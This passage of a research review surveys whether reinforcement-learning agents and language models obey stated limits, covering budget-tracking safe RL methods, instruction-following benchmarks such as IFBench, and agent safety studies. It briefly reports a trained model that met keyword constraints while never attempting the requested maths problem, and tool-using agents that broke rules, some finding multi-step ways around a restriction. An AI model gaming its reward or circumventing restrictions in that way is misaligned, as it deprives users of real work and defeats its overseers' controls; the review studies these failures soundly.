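*SB-TRPO* (2025) argues for a cost limit of zero wherever an agent must never enter an unsafe state. Costs can't be negative, so an average of zero requires a cost of zero in essentially every episode. The paper objects that a positive limit permits some violations and forces the designer to choose an arbitrary level of acceptable risk. This objection doesn't apply directly to "at most twice", because the user allows the first two contacts. A designer can still use a zero limit by assigning a cost of 0 to each of the first two contacts and 1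 to each later one. The expected cost is then zero exactly when the agent makes at most two contacts in essentially every episode. This requires a cost function that depends on the number of earlier contacts.

Dong and colleagues' environment works in a similar way, ending an episode at the first violation. Its average cost is the share of episodes with a violation, which matches the meaning of the sentence much better than an average number of contacts does. But an agent that breaks the limit also loses any reward it could have collected afterwards. This gives even an agent trained only for reward some reason to obey, though such an agent still broke its constraint in most episodes. A household robot would keep running after crossing the carpet a third time, but these experiments can't show whether an agent that has broken a limit would try to avoid breaking it further.

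### Giving the agent its remaining budget

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, include the remaining budget in the agent's observation. It starts at the limit d and falls by the cost of each step:

z_0 = d, z_{t+1} = (z_t − l_t) / γ_l

Here l_t is the cost at step t. The experiments set the discount factor γ_l to 1, so this is ordinary subtraction. If z falls below zero, the agent receives a fixed penalty at every step instead of its usual task feedback. In theory, an infinite penalty would make the best policy stay within the budget with probability one, if some policy can. In practice the penalty has to be finite. When it was raised from 0 to 100, fewer episodes exceeded the budget, but at 10,000 and 100,000 more did, apparently because such large values disrupted training.

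In one of their experiments, trained agents behaved like the one that touches lava 0 or 4 times. The task was to balance a double pendulum. Two standard methods that limit the average cost, Lagrangian TRPO and CPO, met the limit by prioritising the task from some starting positions and safety from others, so the cost varied widely between episodes. Sauté's agent performed best overall.

Removing the remaining budget from the observation made the agent overcautious. It left much of its budget unused and did worse at the task, presumably because it couldn't tell how much was left. In a simpler pendulum task, where all episodes started in nearly the same position, removing this information made little difference.

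Sootla and colleagues also trained agents with a budget of 60 and tested them with budgets of 40 and 80, without further training. The agents performed similarly to those trained for these budgets, apart from a few episodes that exceeded the limit. The budget of 40 was partly familiar, since an agent that starts with 60 may have 40 left later in the episode, but it never has 80. Agents trained on budgets drawn at random from 5 to 100 stayed within the limits more reliably, but both 40 and 80 were within their training range.

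In a more complex robot environment, agents trained with Sauté still exceeded the budget in a few episodes, so they did not fully meet the theory's "with probability one" guarantee. The two standard methods exceeded the budget regularly, though they did better at the task on average.

Including a budget in an agent's observation doesn't guarantee that the agent will stay within the limit in every episode. BCRL, the method in *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026), also tracks a budget, and allows an action only if the least the agent can expect to use afterwards fits within what is left. For example, an agent with one lava step left can't enter a one-way passage that contains two lava tiles. BCRL can learn from recorded episodes alone.

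When actions have uncertain results, simple subtraction can leave the agent in a position where no action fits the budget. BCRL then tracks a different quantity:

δ′ = V(s′) + (δ − Q(s, a)) / γ

δ is the current budget and δ′ the next one. Q(s, a) is the smallest expected cost after taking action a in state s, and V(s′) is the smallest expected cost from the state the agent actually reaches. With γ = 1, suppose that the agent may touch lava twice and opens a door. Half the time it finds a clear path, and half the time it finds a corridor with four unavoidable lava tiles. The expected cost is 2, so BCRL allows the action. On the clear path the budget becomes 0, and in the corridor it becomes 4. The agent has met its average limit of two but broken "at most twice" half the time. Brahmanage and Kumar claim a guarantee only for the expected cost, and this example follows from their rule. For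 a person's sentence, the agent should not open the door if it has a safer way through.

### New limits as plain numbers

Some methods take the limit as a number, so the agent doesn't have to read it from a sentence. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested one in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, using simulated robots that run or drive in circles and incur costs for leaving a safe area or, in some tasks, moving too fast. They collected practice episodes with cost limits of 20, 40 and 60, then tested every multiple of five from 10 to 70.

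Their method, CCPO, estimates future rewards and costs at unfamiliar limits with

Q(s, a | ε) = ψ(s, a) · z(ε)

The vector ψ describes the situation and the action, and z describes the limit ε. Data from all three limits help to train ψ, so only z has to generalise to a new number. CCPO then calculates which actions would best balance reward and cost at various limits and trains the policy to choose them. The policy can therefore be trained on limits for which nobody collected episodes. These limits still count as "unseen" here, which is a weaker sense of the word than being kept out of training altogether.

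The table shows the average excess cost at these limits. One alternative adds the limit to the agent's observation. The other two mix the actions of policies trained for the nearest limits. For a limit of 30, for example, they give equal weight to the policies for 20 and 40.

| Task | CCPO | Limit added to observation | Mixed PPO policies | Mixed TRPO policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circle | 0.83 | 6.29 | 3.40 | 5.59 |
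| Car, circle | 1.49 | 12.74 | 11.07 | 9.14 |
| Drone, circle | 0.47 | 14.97 | 0.21 | 7.23 |
| Drone, run | 0.33 | 9.96 | 11.18 | 60.39 |
| Ant, run | 3.25 | 7.76 | 6.73 | 0.03 |

CCPO clearly generalised better than an agent that only received the limit as a number. Mixing policies was safer than CCPO in two cases. With the circling drone, the PPO mixture earned a reward of only 343, against CCPO's 626, so caution may explain why it was safer. With the running ant, the TRPO mixture exceeded its limits less and earned nearly as much as CCPO (605 against 660). These averages combine limits inside and outside the range from 20 to 60, so they can't show how much harder the outer ones were.

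CCPO's policy receives the original limit but not the remaining budget. The limit adjusts how cautiously the policy acts, but the policy has no direct way to detect when it has reached that limit. An excess of 0.83, which is small for a limit of 40, is also large for a limit of two.

*Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) went more clearly outside the training range. Its model, CDT, learns from recorded episodes to choose actions that match a target reward and a target cost. CDT stayed safe when the target cost was higher than any in the data, whereas a simpler imitation model either had sharply higher costs or earned less reward. This test is fairly easy, because an agent can pass it by ignoring the increase. If an agent trained on limits up to five treats "at most seven" as "at most five", it never breaks the limit and loses only some reward. Obeying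 a limit below the trained range is stronger evidence, since the old behaviour would violate it.

Results from *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) show that a model's behaviour can barely change when the limit does. The paper compares its method, CAPS, with CDT under limits that rise sixfold from the tightest setting (5 and 10) to the loosest (30 and 60). In a task called PointButton1, CDT's actual cost rose by only about a fifth between these settings. Its cost fell from 9.56 times the limit to 1.93 times mainly because the limit rose. In PointCircle1, by contrast, CDT's cost stayed between 58% and 92% of the limit. CAPS kept its cost in PointButton1 below the two looser sets of limits, but its normalised reward there was at most 0.07, compared with about 0.5 for CDT.

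Several papers try to improve on CDT. *GAS* (2026) reports that, in complex tasks, CDT breaks tight limits and is too cautious under loose ones, while its own method does well across the range. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a cost penalty that adjusts automatically during training. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports better adaptation than CDT, which it attributes to training with estimates of future costs.

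Brahmanage and Kumar provide the broadest comparison, which covers 38 tasks and includes CDT, CAPS and two methods from 2025, CCAC and LSPC. Each entry gives the normalised reward, then the cost as a multiple of the limit, so a cost above 1 violates the limit.

| Method | Safety Gym (21 tasks) | Bullet Gym (8 tasks) | MetaDrive (9 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 |
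| CAPS | 0.36 / 0.76 | 0.57 / 0.86 | 0.38 / 0.54 |
| CCAC | 0.41 / 3.18 | 0.54 / 1.07 | −0.06 / 0.07 |
| LSPC | 0.34 / 1.10 | 0.60 / 1.01 | 0.74 / 1.24 |
| BCRL | 0.38 / 0.57 | 0.58 / 0.67 | 0.69 / 0.81 |

Only CAPS and BCRL averaged below the limit in all three groups. BCRL earned slightly more reward than CAPS in the first two and much more in MetaDrive. CCAC had a tiny cost in the MetaDrive driving tasks but also a negative reward, which suggests the car hardly drove. These averages cover three limits per task, so a method could exceed the tightest limit and still average below the limit overall. BCRL also trained on limits drawn at random from a wide range, so the comparison tests one policy at several limits but doesn't test limits beyond its training.

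### From number words to new limits

None of the studies described here tests an unseen number word together with an unseen limit. Yang and colleagues tested new sentences with trained limits, and Yao and colleagues tested new limits without sentences. Connecting the two systems would be easy, since a language model could pass the number 2 from "at most twice" to a policy that accepts any budget. But the combined system could still fail even if each part worked separately, because the language model also has to identify the unit and the policy has to treat the number as a limit on each episode.

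Researchers could test this directly with HazardWorld's texts by removing every sentence with a limit of three from training, then using maps on which each additional lava step shortens the route. An agent that understands the limits should step on lava twice under "at most twice", three times under the unseen "at most three times" and four times under "at most four times". An agent that stops at two in all three cases violates no limit, so researchers would have to count the lava steps it left unused to see that it ignored the number.

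## Does training language models on written constraints carry over to new kinds?

The small agents in the earlier sections trained on few distinct prohibitions; HazardWorld's grid texts, for example, probably had fewer than forty meanings. Variety seems to matter, since Hill and colleagues' agent applied "not" to new objects far better after practising with a hundred words than with six. Developers can train a large language model on tens of thousands of prompts that contain written constraints, so one might expect it to learn to obey any written constraint.

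### A program as the judge

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, tested this expectation with constraints that a short program can check, such as a ban on exclamation marks or a maximum number of sentences. Each training prompt combines an ordinary request with one or more of these constraints. The model writes 16 answers to the prompt, and a program checks each one. The training algorithm, GRPO, then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. The reward for an answer to a prompt with n constraints is

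R = Σ v_i m_i w_i, summed over i = 1 to n

where v_i is the result of the check on constraint i, and m_i and w_i are a multiplier and a weight that the designer sets. If both are 1 throughout and each passed check counts as 1, an answer that avoids exclamation marks but runs over the sentence limit earns 1 out of 2.

The checking program acts like the cost function in a CMDP, except that its output goes directly into the reward. As with POLCO's labelled masks, a developer has to write a check for every kind of constraint used in training. *VerIF* (2025) relaxes this requirement by using a second language model as the verifier, which allows training on constraints that are hard to check with code.

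### How new were the test constraints?

Pyatkin and colleagues treat a constraint as a template with blanks, such as "at most N sentences". The standard benchmark, IFEval, has 25 templates. They wrote 29 more for training (IFTrain) and another 58 for a new benchmark, IFBench. They created 300 test prompts by adding IFBench constraints to requests that real users had sent to chatbots, which were also absent from training. IFBench is meant to hold out whole kinds of constraint, not just sentences as HazardWorld's random split did.

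Some of the kinds are less new than others. The table compares a few templates from the two lists.

| IFTrain (training) | IFBench (test) |
|---|---|
| Put a keyword at word m of sentence n | Put a keyword at word m of sentence n |
| No two adjacent words may start with consecutive letters of the alphabet | No two consecutive words may start with the same letter |
| No lowercase word may appear more than N times | No word may be repeated more than N times |
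| Copy the text between two character positions | Copy the text between two word positions |
| Include a palindrome | Include at least ten palindromes |

The first pair is the same constraint in nearly identical words, although Pyatkin and colleagues describe the two sets as separate. The other pairs are closely related. But nothing in IFTrain resembles "alternate between words with odd and even numbers of syllables". An average over all 58 templates therefore mixes constraints that are new to different degrees.

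### Scores before and after training

The models in the table have seven or eight billion parameters, or come from the similarly open OLMo 2 family. "Familiar" is accuracy on IFEval, whose templates were part of the training, and "new" is accuracy on IFBench. The models in the last three rows started as base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, so they have no scores from before this training.

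| Starting model | Familiar, before | Familiar, after | New, before | New, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 81.1% | 92.2% | 25.5% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | 74.7% | 89.1% | 31.3% | 45.9% |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7% | 74.5% | 16.7% | 44.6% |
| Llama 3.1 base | – | 88.2% | – | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5 base | – | 87.8% | – | 53.7% |
| OLMo 2 base | – | 70.4% | – | 46.6% |

The training clearly carried over to some extent. Tülu's accuracy rose by 19 percentage points on the new constraints, compared with 11 on the familiar ones. However, training removed only 26% of its failures on new constraints, compared with 59% on familiar ones.

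The base models did better on new constraints than the instruction-trained ones, and Pyatkin and colleagues credit the reasoning that these models wrote before each answer. That is plausible, since a model that reasons can plan an answer around an unfamiliar rule. But the base models were also allowed much longer outputs and had not already been trained to answer in a particular way, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

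Pyatkin and colleagues conclude from the gap between IFEval and IFBench scores that most models overfit to IFEval's small set of constraints. This is probably true to some degree, but IFBench is also harder by design. Writing exactly two statements for every question would be difficult even for a model trained on that constraint. To separate the effects of novelty and difficulty, someone could train a model on half of the IFBench templates and compare its scores on the two halves.

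One of their experiments comes closer to testing transfer to new kinds of constraint by leaving one category out of training and testing on IFEval as before. Leaving out constraints on upper and lower case, or on format, barely changed the overall score, while leaving out those on length or keywords lowered it most. The small effect of leaving out case or format is little evidence that practice on one kind of constraint teaches another, because Tülu was already best at those two categories. Before any of this training, it scored 83% on case and 94% on format, against 79% on keywords and 69% on length.

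### More kinds, more rules, wider numbers

Training on varied constraints might teach a general skill. Pyatkin and colleagues trained Tülu on all 29 IFTrain templates plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 from IFEval. More templates improved the IFEval score, as expected, but made less difference on IFBench. They still judge that a larger and more varied set helps. The evidence for this is limited, because going from 34 to 54 templates is a small increase given how many things a user might forbid.

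Training with several constraints per prompt helped more clearly. Using up to five or six led to better scores than using up to three, even though IFEval prompts contain at most three and IFBench prompts at most two. The best IFBench results came from training with more than one constraint per prompt. A likely reason is that a model can't satisfy five constraints at once by repeating a single memorised pattern.

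Pyatkin and colleagues also tried new numbers in the test, which is the closest any study in this report comes to testing an unseen limit stated in words. In training, a blank such as the maximum number of sentences took values from 20 to 40. In the test it took values from 1 to 20, which makes a maximum harder to meet. Models trained on the higher range consistently scored lower than models trained on the test range. Models trained on a wider range that included the test values did as well as those trained on the test range alone, and often better. So training on large limits did not fully prepare the models for small ones. However, the scores pool all the templates that contain blanks, and many of these blanks set minimums or exact counts.

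### Few of the constraints are prohibitions

Only two of IFBench's 58 templates are plain prohibitions. One bans whitespace, and the other bans consecutive words with the same first letter. Two more only set upper limits, one on how often a word may recur and one on the share of very common words such as "the". Nearly all the rest require the model to include, copy or arrange something. A few of these add a ban ("Do not give any explanation"), and others can be restated as bans. For example, "use only words with prime lengths" forbids every four-letter word.

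The published scores don't separate these groups. The prohibition on consecutive first letters and the limit on repeated words are in the "words" category, where Tülu's accuracy rose from 7% to 48%. But 11 of that category's 13 templates are neither a plain prohibition nor a maximum. With 300 prompts for 58 templates, even a separate score for the two prohibitions would rest on only about ten prompts. IFBench therefore provides very little evidence about new prohibitions, although it measures how well models follow new output rules in general.

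*Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found compliance above 99% when a constraint matched what a model would have written anyway, and a gap of 9.3 percentage points when it went against the model's habits. "Use X" also appeared easier to follow than "do not use Y", presumably because a ban requires the model to suppress something it was about to do. Most real prohibitions require this, because people rarely forbid what nobody would do. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) treats obeying a negative instruction as a separate ability from understanding it.

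A prohibition can still have a large effect. In *Don't Say It!* (2026), language models described a word without using certain related words, as in the party game Taboo. Unlike HazardWorld, the study included a control in which the models did not receive the list of banned words. With reasoning turned off, gpt-oss-20b produced acceptable descriptions 24.7% of the time without the list and 72.2% with it. Turning on reasoning improved compliance further. The banned words change from round to round, but the kind of rule ("don't say these words") stays the same and is common in ordinary training data, so this too tests new words in a familiar prohibition.

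### Obeying the rule and forgetting the request

In the gridworld, an agent could avoid every violation by standing still. Language models can similarly follow constraints without doing the task. Pyatkin and colleagues give an example in which the prompt posed a maths problem about the price of flowers and required certain keywords, highlighted sections and at least 972 words. The trained model repeatedly printed the keywords in bold and never attempted the problem.

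That is an extreme case, but training did measurably lower the quality of the model's answers. Tülu's score on AlpacaEval 2, which rates answers to open-ended requests, fell from 33.5 to 21.3 after training. Its results on school maths and general knowledge fell by only one or two points. When GPT-4.1 judged how well the answers met the request, ignoring the constraints, it rated the model higher before training than after.

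Pyatkin and colleagues tried to fix this by adding a second reward. An answer that satisfied at least part of the constraints gained an extra point if a preference model rated it highly, and otherwise lost half a point. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6. They describe the resulting loss in instruction following as slight, which is fair for the familiar constraints, where accuracy was 86.1%. But the model scored 30% on IFBench, so it lost about three quarters of its improvement on new constraints. This run lasted 1,100 steps, compared with about 2,000 for a typical run, so more training might have recovered some of that improvement. It is still unclear how much of it a model can keep while answering the question.

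### The scores of 2026 models

When IFBench came out in 2025, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. Scores have since risen a lot. *Why Artificial Analysis uses Ai2's IFBench instruction-following eval*, published in May 2026 by Ai2, the institute that created the benchmark, lists Grok 4.20 at 82.9%, Gemini 3 Flash Preview at 78.0% and GPT-5.5 at 75.9%. Three Claude models, including Opus 4.7, scored between 54.3% and 58.6%. A later version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, has Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, barely above the top score in May.

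General ability doesn't explain these differences. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored the same on Artificial Analysis's broader capability index, but Gemini was about 20 points ahead on IFBench. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis says that models rarely get better at following complex instructions as a by-product of progress on coding and tool use, where developers concentrate their training.

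The newer scores are also harder to interpret because IFBench's templates, the IFTrain constraints and the training code have been public since 2025. A developer could have trained on constraints like these, deliberately or not, and the sharp clustering by model family would fit a difference in training recipes. A score of 83% shows that a model can follow most of these rules, but not that the rules were new to it, as they were to Tülu.

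### Rewarding attention to the constraint

The answers in IFBench are mostly ordinary prose, while an agent has to plan. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARL*, trained language models to write plans that satisfy constraints, such as a travel itinerary within a budget and without driving. They added a reward for paying attention to the constraints:

R(x, y) = R_task(x, y) + α D_KL[ π(y | x) ‖ π(y | x without constraints) ]

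Here x is the request, y is the plan, and R_task is 1 for a valid plan and 0 otherwise. D_KL measures how much the model's probabilities change when the constraints are removed from the request, and is zero if they don't change. The weight α was 0.001. Training therefore includes a control from the start of this report, which was to withhold the text of the constraints.

The second term rewards any change, not only the right one. A model that responded to "no self-driving" by choosing a hire car more often would also receive it, so the task reward has to favour the right change. On the TravelPlanner benchmark, Qwen3-8B produced a fully valid plan for 2.2% of requests before training, 45.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 56.1% with the added reward. There were 180 test requests, so the gain from 45.0% to 56.1% is 20 plans. Training used only 45 requests.

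These main tests used new requests with the same kinds of constraint as in training. For example, a model trained on budgets, cuisines and means of transport had to apply them to another trip. CARL is therefore evidence that a reward can make a model use the constraint text, which it must do to obey a new prohibition, but it is not evidence that the model would obey one.

### Agents that act

Studies of language models that act in an environment also tend to test generalisation to something other than new prohibitions. *From History to State* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to shop on a simulated website. Its success rate was 76.8% on the original requests, 75.8% on combinations of requirements not seen in training, and 72.2% on paraphrases. New wording lowered success more than new combinations did, though it ought to be the mildest kind of novelty. But the requirements concerned what to buy, so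 they were goals rather than prohibitions.

*AgentBoundary* (2026) trains agents to replace unsafe steps with safe ones and keeps whole families of scenarios out of training. But the training pool covers the same categories of risk as the test, so a good result would show transfer to new situations under familiar rules. Many of the other training methods that *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) reviews teach an agent when to carry out a request, refuse it or ask for confirmation. That is a different skill from doing the task while obeying an extra rule. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) pairs written policies with unfamiliar scenarios, but it trains a separate guard rather than the agent. With that guard, 7.89% of attacks still succeeded in the less familiar group.

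Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, give a reason to expect safe behaviour to generalise poorly to new tasks even when the rules stay the same. They trained agents to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety, then measured how far the agents departed from their teacher on familiar and new tasks. One agent, a small language model, worked on customer records in a simulated web browser. Its safe teacher, GPT-5.2, followed rules such as not saving personal information without notifying the user. Another agent flew a simulated quadcopter, with certain regions off limits. The departures were measured in different units in the two settings.

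| Agent and teacher | Error, familiar tasks | Error, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Browser, unsafe teacher | 15.8 | 16.9 |
| Browser, safe teacher | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Quadcopter, unsafe teacher | 0.3 | 24.8 |
| Quadcopter, safe teacher | 0.6 | 144.7 |

Both kinds of teacher were about equally easy to imitate on familiar tasks, but the safe ones were much harder to imitate on new tasks. Slutzky and colleagues argue that this difficulty is partly inherent in safety. Their theory uses the Lipschitz constant, the most that the correct behaviour can change relative to a change in the task. For a class of linear control problems, they prove that this constant can be far larger when the controller must also withstand disturbances. The example map illustrates how prohibitions could have a similar effect. If the key moves by one tile, the shortest route changes by about one step, but the shortest safe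 route may switch to the other side of the lava. An agent that guesses from similar tasks will then be badly wrong.

The theorem covers disturbances, not forbidden states, and its bound doesn't guarantee a larger constant in every case. In the experiments, a departure from the teacher isn't necessarily a violation. Only GPT-5.2 received the safety rules as text. The small model received the task and the web pages, so it had to learn the rules from examples and could not have read a new rule.

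*Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) also derives its constraints from demonstrations. The experiment is tiny, with ten trials per method on a 5 × 5 grid described in sentences such as "You are in room (2, 3)". In the basic version, the learned constraint is a table with one number for each action in each room, not a sentence. After a second danger zone appeared, the agent using this table averaged 1.5 violations per episode, compared with 2.6 for an agent without constraints, but it reached the goal safely only 23% of the time. A version based on a small language model, DistilBERT, committed no violations but succeeded only 20% of the time, while the same model with a hand-written constraint succeeded 90% of the time. Training continued after the new zone appeared, with demonstrations that took it into account,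 so the experiment tested adaptation rather than zero-shot generalisation.

### From commas to lava

Like an agent, a language model proceeds step by step, producing one word or part of a word at a time, and some output rules depend on earlier steps. To obey "no word more than three times", the model has to keep a count, much as an agent does under "lava at most three times". Results on such rules are therefore relevant to how well agents read a constraint and, to some extent, to how well they keep track of a budget.

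These results are much less relevant to the other steps between reading a prohibition and avoiding a hazard. Whether an answer contains a comma depends only on its text, so the model doesn't have to perceive a hazard or predict how its actions will affect the world. It can also revise a finished answer, whereas a robot can't take back a step onto lava. Pyatkin and colleagues' trained version of Qwen2.5 Instruct satisfied 45.9% of the IFBench constraints when they came with the request, but 71.7% when it was asked to rewrite a finished answer. The model trained from the Qwen2.5 base showed no such benefit.

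Language-model agents are an intermediate case because they act by writing commands to software tools, so good behaviour in text should be most likely to carry over to actions here. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) gave models the same prompts and policies with and without working tools. Models that complied in text broke the rules once they could act, and some found multi-step ways around a restriction. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), which checks for 20 forbidden actions across 2,304 prompts, cites Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), who similarly found that requests a model refuses in chat often lead to unsafe tool calls. These studies examine safety policies and harmful requests, not household-style bans, but they count against assuming that a model that follows a rule in text will also follow it when acting.

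*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) goes further and argues that training can't make actions safe. Whether deleting a record is harmful depends on what the user authorised, and the paper contends that this information is missing from the model's input. It recommends enforcing permissions outside the model, as the safety filters in earlier sections do. The argument is too strong for written prohibitions, since a sentence such as "do not delete files that other people are using" puts some of that information into the input. But the sentence doesn't specify which files those are, so an agent has to find out before it acts, and the answer may change between commands.
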